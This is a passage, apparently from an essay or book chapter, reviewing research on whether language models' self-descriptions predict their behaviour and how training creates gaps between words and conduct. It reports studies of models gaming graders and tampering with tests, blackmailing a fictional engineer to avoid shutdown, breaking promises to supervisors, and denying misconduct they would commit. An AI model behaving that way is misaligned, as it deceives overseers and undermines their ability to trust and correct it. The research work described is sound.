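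The ranking is only a rough guide, because the interventions involved different people and different kinds of behaviour. An information campaign may do badly because most of its audience already knows the facts. Easier access may do well because many people already want what it offers. For a fairer comparison, researchers could assign students at the same canteen to a class, an if-then plan or a rearranged menu, then track their receipts for a year.

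Teaching did change behaviour in the Riverside classes, but the circumstances were favourable. Many students had no settled opinion about meat, the conclusion was a specific action, and they could order a vegetarian dish in the same restaurant. In such conditions, argument and discussion may be enough for a modest change. They are less likely to help someone who already agrees but finds the alternative expensive, unpleasant or out of reach.

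If a person agrees with a goal and has the opportunity to act on it but keeps forgetting or slipping into routine, a plan is a sensible first step, and repetition can then make the new action habitual. If the person is tempted each time, or cannot tell when a bias is affecting them, it is safer to change the situation beforehand. For example, a man who wants to drink less can keep no alcohol at home, so that he does not have to resist it every evening.

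## Do language models behave as they say they would?

Researchers study the say-do gap in language models much as psychologists study it in people. They ask a model what it values or how it would behave, give it situations in which it has to act, and measure how closely its answers match its actions. Models are convenient subjects because a researcher can ask the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next. Nobody knows whether a language model can be sincere, but these studies do not depend on that, because they only compare a model's answers about itself with the rest of its output.

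A correlation between stated and actual behaviour can measure different things. The studies of people's attitudes checked whether those with more favourable attitudes did more of the corresponding behaviour. A study of models can likewise check whether the model that describes itself as the most cautious is the most cautious. It can also check whether a single model acts most often on the values it rates highest, or whether it can predict where it will misbehave. A model may do well on one of these checks and badly on another, so the correlations are not directly comparable.

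### Values and choices

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models on 56 human values, such as loyalty and social power, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They placed each value in 132 contexts, one for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. In each context, the model first rated how far it agreed with the value. Separately, it chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. In the context of work in India, for example, a model disagreed with social power as a value but chose to make decisions for the team and hold everyone to its deadlines.

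Ratings and actions conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. Many of the matches could have occurred by chance, because the models agreed with most values and usually chose the action that expressed them. A model that accepted three-quarters of the values in each task, with no connection between the two, would still give matching answers in about 62% of cases. Shen and colleagues therefore used an F1 score, which here measures how closely the two tasks match on the values a model rejects. It is 1 if the model rejects exactly the same values in both tasks and about .3 if it answers at random. Average scores ranged from .18 for GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, to .56 for GPT-4o-mini. In nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's mismatches, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

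Some of these mismatches may come from the test itself. A language model wrote the actions, and people from the countries concerned judged 88% of a sample correct. The 12% error rate is not much lower than the mismatch rate. An agent can also dislike social power and still hold a team to its deadlines.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared how closely models' and people's stated values matched their choices. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions, in which each option expressed a different one of ten broad values, such as security or achievement. Ten models and 47 Americans answered questions from this set and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The importance they gave each value on the questionnaire correlated with how often they chose it in the advice questions, at .32 for the models and .41 for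 the people.

When the researchers named a value and asked four of the models to pick the option that best expressed it, the models chose correctly about 89% of the time, so they had not simply misunderstood the options.

Models therefore look about as inconsistent as people, but neither figure is precise. Each correlation is based on only ten pairs of numbers, so a value of .32 can easily arise by chance. Testing ten models adds little information, because they made almost identical choices. The people differed widely, and when a question came up twice they gave the same answer only 69% of the time, which limits how well any questionnaire could predict their choices. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility also predicts a weak correlation, because the questionnaire covers general values and the other questions concern particular decisions.

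Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched their questions more closely to the behavior they tested. They reworded items from personality questionnaires as statements about giving advice, asked 25 models how far they agreed, and tested each statement with several scenarios. All the models rated their impulsiveness in the lower half of the scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. In a scenario from another part of the study, Grok 4 advised someone to book a flash-sale trip to Iceland before checking their savings or work schedule.

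The share of impulsive advice depends on which scenarios the researchers write, so 50% is not a natural dividing line. Taubenfeld and colleagues also told the models to commit to one option, which ruled out a cautious "it depends". A more informative result is that the models' ratings often did not predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

Models sometimes describe themselves less favourably than their behaviour warrants. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour. The largest gap was in rash action under strong negative emotion, where the models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were. Their behaviour also varied by an average of 23.4 points across four kinds of task, including making first-person decisions and giving advice, so no single self-description could be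 accurate for all four.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Psychologists designed most of these questionnaires for people, so models might describe themselves inaccurately only because the questions do not suit them. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Their answers varied along five main traits, and each model described itself very consistently.

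To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models the same 20 ordinary requests, five times each. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses for the five traits, and three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500. The table shows how closely the scores agreed across the models.

| Trait | Self-reports and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
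| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | .18 | .59 |
| Deference (keeps to the request, withholds judgement) | -.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness (refuses doubtful requests) | -.14 | .63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

The average correlation of .09 has a margin of error from -.07 to .18, so self-reports were at best a weak guide to behaviour overall. The human ratings were reliable enough for a stronger link to show up. A perfect questionnaire would have correlated .55 to .78 with them, depending on the trait, but the actual correlations were far lower.

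People and AI judges agreed most about guardedness, so the models seem to have differed in ways that observers could see. But the models' self-descriptions didn't help identify the guarded ones. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, described itself as far less guarded than average, while human raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity may be an exception to the general result, but with only 25 models, its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from -.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

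The study has two weaknesses as a test of particular traits. It aimed only four of its 20 requests at each trait, and a model that is cautious about some subjects may have had no chance to show it. The self-reports also depended on the form of the questions. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' new ranking was unrelated to the original one. A different questionnaire might therefore match the models' behavior better, although nothing in the results suggests which one.

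On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. A developer who used only AI judges to check the self-reports would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive, but it is still a reason to include human raters.

### Predicting misbehaviour

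A developer may care less about a model's personality than about where it will misbehave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied this with nine models. They tested three of them both with and without written reasoning, and so count 12 models in all. They used nine tests of behaviour, which recorded, among other things, how often a model:

- gave up a correct answer when the user insisted on a wrong one
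- chose an exam answer it believed was wrong because that answer earned more points
- treated applicants for loans, jobs or parole differently because of their age, race or sex
- asserted something it did not believe when its instructions pressed it to
- used a forbidden tool under pressure, or broke an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets in a simulated company.

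One of the nine tests measured only knowledge and involved no misconduct.

Each test covers many situations. In the first test listed, the situations are exam subjects, and a model might give up 40% of its correct answers in law but only 10% in mathematics. Blandfort and Pawar asked the model to predict its rate in each situation, and correlated the predictions with its actual rates. A high correlation would mean the model could predict where it was most likely to give way. They also tried to predict the model's behaviour without asking it about itself.

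| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| **From a description of the situation** | |
| The model, about itself | .04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | .16 |
| **From the model's record in other situations** | |
| The model, about itself | .19 |
| A different model, about this one | .28 |
| **From the exact test questions** | |
| The model, about itself | .24 |
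| The model, about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Other models, about themselves | .35 |
| **Without asking any model** | |
| How other models behaved | .53 |

When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. In some tests they nearly always answered that they would not misbehave, whatever the situation, so their answers could not show where the risk was greater. Predictions were better (.22) when the models were asked which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave, perhaps because they did not have to admit to any particular rate.

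Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation for direct predictions to .24, still only about a quarter of what a perfect predictor could typically have achieved given the random variation in the measurements.

### Why ask about AI agents in general?

A correlation of .24 may reflect general knowledge about AI assistants rather than modest self-knowledge. For example, a model might correctly predict that it will give way more often in law than in mathematics. It may have some information about its own tendencies, but if most assistants give way more often in law, general knowledge about assistants would produce the same prediction.

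To separate these explanations, Blandfort and Pawar used a generic control, asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If a model had special information about itself, its predictions should have been less accurate when the question was no longer about it. The two sets of predictions were about equally accurate (.28 against .24, a difference that chance could explain).

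The generic control resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison between people and outside observers, except that the same model is both subject and observer. Blandfort and Pawar also gave a different model the record of how the first had behaved in other situations, and it predicted the first model's behaviour better than the first model did from the same record. In the study by Morris and colleagues, by contrast, people did better than their observers.

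In another check, the researchers compared each model's answers about itself with the behaviour of every model. The answers correlated .27 with the model's own behaviour and .25 with the other models' behaviour, so a reader could hardly have used the behaviour to tell which model had given which answers.

These comparisons would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing distinctive to know about itself. On the knowledge test they nearly did, and only about 4% of the reliable variation between situations was specific to one model. In the tests with the airline's rules, that share was up to about 97%, yet the models predicted their own rule-breaking poorly even after seeing the opening of each task (.11). This is limited evidence, because the test scored only seven situations and the models had to predict a long exchange from its beginning.

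Blandfort and Pawar found one possible trace of self-knowledge. When each model predicted its own behaviour with the exact questions in view, its predictions still had a small correlation with what it did (.12) after they allowed for how other models behaved. This correlation came mainly from the tests of bias and of giving way to users. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model could achieve it by reading the questions well, without knowing anything about itself.

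Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general clearly made their answers more flattering. In six tests where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates for themselves averaging 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. When the models could see the exact questions, the difference was nine points. In the knowledge test, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. The people in Dunning's studies flattered themselves similarly. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the comparisons they had planned.

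The three larger models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not predict themselves noticeably better than the six smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage. Some of the larger models never misbehaved in certain tests, which left no differences to predict. They may also have detected that they were being tested and behaved better as a result.

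### Preferences that do predict behaviour

Some of a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour much better. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models choose which recipient of donations they preferred in every pair among 72, and ranked the recipients from these choices. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to give money to. Rankings based on this advice were almost identical to those based on the stated preferences, with correlations of .94 to .98.

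The models also refused to give advice more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low (.57 to .83). This is better evidence that the preferences affect behaviour, because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Three of the models described the choice as a personal decision for the user in nearly all refusals involving favoured recipients, but in only 51% to 61% of those involving the least favoured.

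We would expect the models' advice to agree closely with their stated preferences, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. Davidson and Jaccard similarly predicted contraceptive use best when they asked about that exact behaviour. Slama and colleagues did not ask the models what AI assistants in general would prefer. Their results show that the models' preferences were stable and carried over to a new conversation, but not that a model knows its own preferences better than another model would.

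The preferences had little effect on the models' performance. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn a donation for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or solving computer security puzzles, but they tested only ten recipients for each model and could have missed a small effect.

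Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their writing, where a model has more room to do well or badly. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and ranked the outcomes by those choices. The models then entered an imaginary competition with essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. They were told in the prompt that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models, which were not shown what the sponsor had promised, judged the entries in pairs.

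| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| An appeal to do well, against no appeal | 77% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" writer | 61% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 41% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognise it. The models had ranked the outcomes very consistently, and their rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. But the rankings did not give the models what Hume would call an impulse to write better. The result for harmful outcomes, however, shows that a promised outcome can affect the work if it is bad enough. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them.

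The question is still open. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted at a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. A preference might affect a model's persistence without affecting the quality of its work, or the reverse.

Preferences may also fail to carry over when a model has to deal directly with someone else's interests. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices in questionnaire-style tasks with their choices in games where the outcome depends on what others do. The models appeared to give more weight to a partner's gains and to the environment in the questionnaire-style tasks than in the games.

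### When the result depends on the question

Researchers often make a model choose between two values even if it has no settled preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how much this affects the results. They ranked 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, first by asking the model which of two values mattered more and then by giving it dilemmas in which the values conflicted.

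When the models had to choose every time, the agreement between the two rankings varied greatly from model to model. When the researchers allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends" in the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking, agreement generally rose, from about .2 to about .7 for Llama-3.1-405B. But when they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models. These models had given so many neutral answers that too few choices remained to produce a reliable ranking.

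So part of the gap in other studies may come from forcing models to state preferences they do not have. The result resembles the finding that people's attitudes predict their behaviour better when they consider those attitudes important. However, the figure of .7 leaves out every abstract comparison on which the model was neutral, so it is not simply the correct one. Someone who wants to know what a model will do in a dilemma may still need an answer about the values involved in those comparisons.

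Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking of values as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. This did not reliably make its choices match the ranking, and in Anthropic's Claude models it made the match worse. *The Personality Illusion* similarly found that instructing a model to adopt a personality changed its questionnaire answers as intended but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour.

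*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that questions about a specific behaviour were more informative than questions about broad personality traits, as Ajzen and Fishbein would have predicted. Self-reports could predict behaviour when the model answered and acted in the same conversation, but in separate conversations the link depended on the task and often disappeared. A model that has just described itself as honest may act honestly because that description is part of the text it is continuing, and a new conversation does not include it.

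### Training a model to predict itself

Developers seldom train a model to predict its own behaviour, so poor predictions might only reflect a lack of training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models further training in this task, and the models learned to predict simple features of their own answers, such as the second letter. The researchers also trained a second model on the first model's answers. The first model still predicted its own answers better than the second model could predict them, which the researchers took as evidence that it had privileged access to its own behaviour. They did not get this result with more complex tasks.

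*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections. The models needed fine-tuning to show strong signs of introspection, so the result may not apply to models without it. The first model may also have had an advantage unrelated to introspection. Models that learned from different data, or that learn in different ways, may differ in what they can easily predict. The second model has to learn the first one's peculiarities from a limited number of examples, whereas the first already has them.

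Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so a model could learn to describe how it behaved before the training rather than after it. Training on one kind of prediction did not broadly improve others. For example, models that learned to predict single answers were no better at predicting how often they would misbehave.

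Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason the two kinds of prediction differ. The model can predict a single answer using much the same processing that would produce it. But that processing does not contain the rate at which the model gives way across 20 law questions. To predict that rate, the model would have to work through the questions, or learn the rate as a separate fact that goes out of date when its behaviour changes. This account fits their results, but they did not test it directly.

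### What is a denial worth?

If a developer asks a model whether it would blackmail someone, it will probably answer no. That answer is weaker evidence the more often models that would blackmail someone also answer no.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models would misbehave in a certain situation. Before asking any one of them whether it would, a developer should put the chance at 20%. Suppose also that 95% of the models that would misbehave deny it when asked, as do 99% of the others. Then 190 models in the first group and 792 in the second deny it, 982 in all. The chance that a model that denies it would misbehave is 190 out of 982, or about 19.3%, so the denial lowers the developer's estimate by less than one percentage point.

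An admission would be much more informative, but it is rare. Ten of the 200 models that would misbehave answer that they would, and so do eight of the 800 that would not. Ten of these 18 would misbehave, so an admission raises the probability of misbehavior from 20% to about 56%. The table compares both answers with two other results, starting from the same probability of 20%.

| Evidence | Share of models that would misbehave | Share of the others | Suspicion afterwards |
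|---|---|---|---|
| The model denies it | 95% | 99% | 19% |
| The model admits it | 5% | 1% | 56% |
| The model denies it, in a group where half of those that would misbehave admit it | 50% | 99% | 11% |
| The model passes a test that catches four in five of those that would misbehave | 20% | 100% | 5% |

These percentages are invented, and the true ones will differ between models and kinds of misconduct. The first row is close to what Blandfort and Pawar found in some tests, where models denied almost all misconduct regardless of how they behaved. Even when they showed models the full blackmail and leaking scenarios, including the instructions and emails, the models' predictions of their own misconduct were close to 0%.

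Asking again does not help much. Ten independent denials would reduce the suspicion from 20% to about 14%, but a model tends to give the same answer for the same reason every time, so a second denial adds little to the first. A more detailed or confident denial is no better as evidence unless models that would misbehave are less likely to give one.

The third row shows that a denial can be useful if the models that would misbehave often admit it. To find such a question, researchers would need to first measure the behaviour of many models, then ask them the question and count the answers separately for those that misbehaved and those that did not. Until someone has done this for a given behaviour, a developer who cannot test a model directly would learn more from how similar models have behaved than from the model's denial. If there is no data on similar models, Blandfort and Pawar recommend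 showing the model the exact situation and asking what AI agents in general would do.

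## How can training give a model words and habits that differ?

Developers train a language model in stages, and the stage that most shapes what it says about itself may have little effect on how it carries out tasks. For example, a model can learn from practice conversations to say that it never cheats, and learn from programming exercises that tampering with the tests earns full marks. But every stage adjusts the same numbers inside the model, called its weights, so what a model learns in one stage can also change how it behaves elsewhere. How much its words and habits differ depends on how much the training in each stage affects behavior outside it.

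### What each stage teaches

A model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, before anyone trains it to act as an assistant. It picks up common descriptions of AI systems during this first stage, including stories about machines that escape human control.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether training a model on descriptions of AI behavior affects its conduct. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then learned to reason and write code, without any safety training. When multiple-choice questions asked them to choose actions in scenarios like those in the documents, their answers differed as expected. But their average conduct did not differ significantly in tasks where they could secretly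 break rules or cheat on impossible programming problems. More documents, or a different kind, might have had a larger effect.

Developers next train the model on conversations. People or other models score its responses, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. "I would tell you if I had made a mistake" probably scores well, but the score is usually based only on the conversation, not on what the model later does with someone's files.

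In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts a problem several times and an automated grader scores each attempt. One common method compares each score with the average for that problem. Suppose a model attempts a hard programming problem eight times. Seven honest attempts fail and score 0, while the eighth scores 1 by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. The average is 1/8. The tampering attempt scores 7/8 above that, so training makes tampering more likely and each honest attempt slightly less likely. The calculation doesn't include what the model would say if asked whether tampering was acceptable.

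### Good conduct in chat, misconduct in tasks

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, found this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, in OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3's code found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and stopped the system from measuring the real running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

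An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but on another set, where models could see the scoring code, it cheated in every run of one task. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR knew of only one case of this kind of cheating among people who had been paid to take the tests.

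The ten answers show that o3 could recognise a plan as cheating once the plan was in front of it, but not that it would have predicted the plan. The question's wording may also have suggested the answer, although on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR did not train o3, so it could only suggest a cause. It pointed out that its tests are more like the exercises in which models learn to get high scores than the conversations in which they learn to follow people's wishes.

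Researchers who control the training can test that explanation. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat in programming exercises and then misbehaved in other ways. After they gave it safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a job.

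A gap can also arise without any reward for misconduct, if good conduct learned in chat fails to carry over to tasks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this is the main reason Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of chat without tools. Misconduct kept falling during a later round of reinforcement learning, which they cite as evidence that reinforcement learning had not caused it. However, that round used exercises meant to make the model harmless, so the result is only weak evidence about exercises that reward only a high score.

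Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured both a model's words and its conduct in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on many documents about clerks who follow a charter for sharing out the work fairly. They then showed the model 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

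The researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones where the clerk broke the charter to hire the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and less often when doing so cost more. But in chat it endorsed the charter about as often as the first model did.

The 164 examples could outweigh so many documents because they were the only examples that showed what to do when fairness cost more. The other 98% fitted both motives. The same thing happened in reverse. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but 46% after 2% of its examples had favoured the charter. Baines and colleagues compare their result with a study by Qi and colleagues, in which a specially trained model took destructive actions to earn reward but looked normal in chat tests.

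Continuing to reward a principle while the model practises tasks does not always prevent the gap. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. They first taught it five rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then gave it reinforcement learning on programming tasks that it could game. In one version, about a quarter of the training consisted of single questions about the rules, with rewards for answers that followed them. These rewards did not reduce cheating on new programming tasks.

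The rules did have some effect on short written exercises, where models that had learned them cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training on tasks. The rules therefore seem to have had the least influence on the kind of task where training had rewarded breaking them. The test was harsher than ordinary training, because the model could cheat in every programming task.

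Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The models that had learned the rules took longer to start doing this, but eventually did it about as often as the original model. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34%. Learning the rules apparently led the models to justify harmful answers more often but did not prevent them.

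### Following the grader

A model whose goal is to help the user and one whose only goal is a high score will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these goals by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.

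The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. They ran this experiment on an early and a late version of o3, both saved during reinforcement learning and without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
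|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developer's leaders would have broken its promise more often in the second column. Both versions broke it less often there, and the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the documents put two of the other three in conflict, the models' behaviour changed much less during training.

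These results suggest another way a model's words and conduct can come to differ. The late version was honest when it had learned that honesty earned reward, but it broke its promise when it had learned that finishing the task earned reward. If a model of this kind expects modest, principled answers to score well in conversation, it may give them for the same reason it cheats on a task. One copy's written reasoning included a plan to make the promise and then break it, which in a person would be lying rather than failing to live up to a sincere belief. The finished o3 also had safety training, so these percentages do not describe the product people used.

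### Models that can describe what they have learned

Training can also change a model's self-description along with its conduct. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, using examples that never labeled the choices as risky. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more demanding test by Plunkett and colleagues. They trained two OpenAI models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for features of the options. The models could then state those weights accurately without looking at their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge about AI assistants.

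Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, made three sizes of GPT-4.1 harmful by training them on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure computer code. Such training is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to reverse the damage with correct answers or secure code. In the table, 0 is harmless and 1 is as harmful as possible.

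| Training | Harmfulness of the model's answers | Stated preference for harmful options | Self-rating as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | .71 | .92 | .62 |
| Then correct answers | .43 | .09 | .14 |
| Insecure code | .39 | .19 | .36 |
| Then secure code | .24 | .05 | .23 |

Before this training, the models' scores were close to zero. Across 15 models, those that rated themselves as more harmful generally were more harmful (a rank correlation of .79). The models trained on code also rated themselves as more harmful, so the pattern isn't limited to models trained to give wrong answers, which might call themselves harmful simply as another wrong answer.

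The corrective training changed words more than conduct. In the trivia models, it removed about nine-tenths of the stated preference for harmful options but only about two-fifths of the harmfulness. Most of the remaining harm came from the two smaller models, since the largest model's harmfulness fell from .80 to .18. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. The researchers counted only the worst of ten answers to each question, so a model could misbehave much less often and still score high for harmfulness.

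Training a model on how someone talks can also change what it does. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that learned to react, in conversations with a counsellor, like a person with a particular belief about themselves. Models that learned to react as if they had no worth mentioned their own needs less often than models that learned the opposite, usually by 12 to 15 percentage points. The beliefs persisted in other roles, though more weakly. But learning to react as if they were unlovable had no clear effect on what the models did.

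These findings seem to conflict with those of Blandfort and Pawar, whose models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The results may differ because the models had learned different kinds of tendencies. Betley, Plunkett and Vaugrante and their colleagues each trained models to have an unusual tendency, using many consistent examples. Ordinary training leaves a model with many tendencies that depend on the situation, and practice conversations may then teach it a standard answer to questions about them. Vaugrante and colleagues also trained their models on example responses, so their result may not apply to tendencies acquired through reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers could reward a model for cheating on tasks and regularly ask it about cheating in new conversations during training.

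### Teaching reasons as well as examples

If good conduct often fails to carry over from one setting to another, teaching a model the reasons for it might help. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of further training for Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model took fictional opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misconduct |
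|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Examples of good conduct that also discuss the ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice was all chat, but training on it improved the model's conduct in scenarios where it had to act for itself. Chat training with the right content can therefore affect conduct in tasks. The advice data was also about a tenth of the size of the other two sets. But reasons may not explain all of the improvement. Before training, Sonnet 4 had rewritten the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, and without that step misconduct was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating.

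de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, isolated the effect of a stated rule with a very simple behaviour. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When every training response began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. The model had learned to write the sentence first and then do what it said.

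However, adding an irrelevant sentence about the question being part of a larger set raised the figure to 62.5%, and nobody knows why. So when training with reasons works better than training with examples alone, the reasons may not account for the whole improvement.

Giving reasons for rules made little difference when training rewarded the opposite conduct. Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of their five rules: one gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the model's constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. After the opposing training, the models misbehaved about equally often with all three versions. This is only one test, with an odd set of reasons, but it is consistent with the limit that Kutasov and colleagues place on their own methods. Developers can also reward good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues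 (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, did so in realistic scenarios and found improvements in areas the training had not covered.

### Is a trained tendency a habit?

Bacon's "custom" is a fair description of part of this process. When developers train a model on example responses, repetition alone strengthens a response, as in Miller's model of habit. In the simplest case, each example changes the model's preferences among possible responses as follows, where p is the probability that the model already gave a response and α is the learning rate:

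- for the response in the example, the preference rises by α × (1 − p)
- for every other response, it falls by α × p

Reinforcement learning multiplies these changes by how far the attempt scored above or below average. For the eight attempts at the programming problem, the multiplier is 7/8 for the tampering attempt and −1/8 for each honest one. If all eight had scored the same, the multiplier would have been zero, and repetition would not have strengthened any behavior. In Miller's model, by contrast, repeating an action eight times strengthens the habit whether or not it is rewarded.

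Trained tendencies also depend on the setting, as habits do. People with a popcorn habit ate stale popcorn in the cinema but much less of it in a meeting room. Khursheed's models learned to cheat on programming tasks but still partly followed the rules in written exercises.

Psychologists use "habit" in a strict sense, for behaviour that persists for a while after its result has lost its value, as when some rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The late version of o3 looked more like it was pursuing a goal. It broke its promise 87% of the time when it held one belief about the grader and 9% when it held the other, although neither copy had practised keeping promises in between. The comparison with rats is imperfect, because the researchers changed the model's beliefs through further training, which may have altered other things too. Højmark and colleagues also point out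 that a model could learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without caring about graders in general. Such a trick would be closer to a habit, and might survive a change in what the model believed about rewards.

A habit also lets a person act without deciding again, whereas o3 often described its plan to cheat before carrying it out. Anna strengthens her habit of driving every time she drives to work, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Cheating a thousand times therefore does not make the model more likely to cheat again, unless developers later train it on those attempts.

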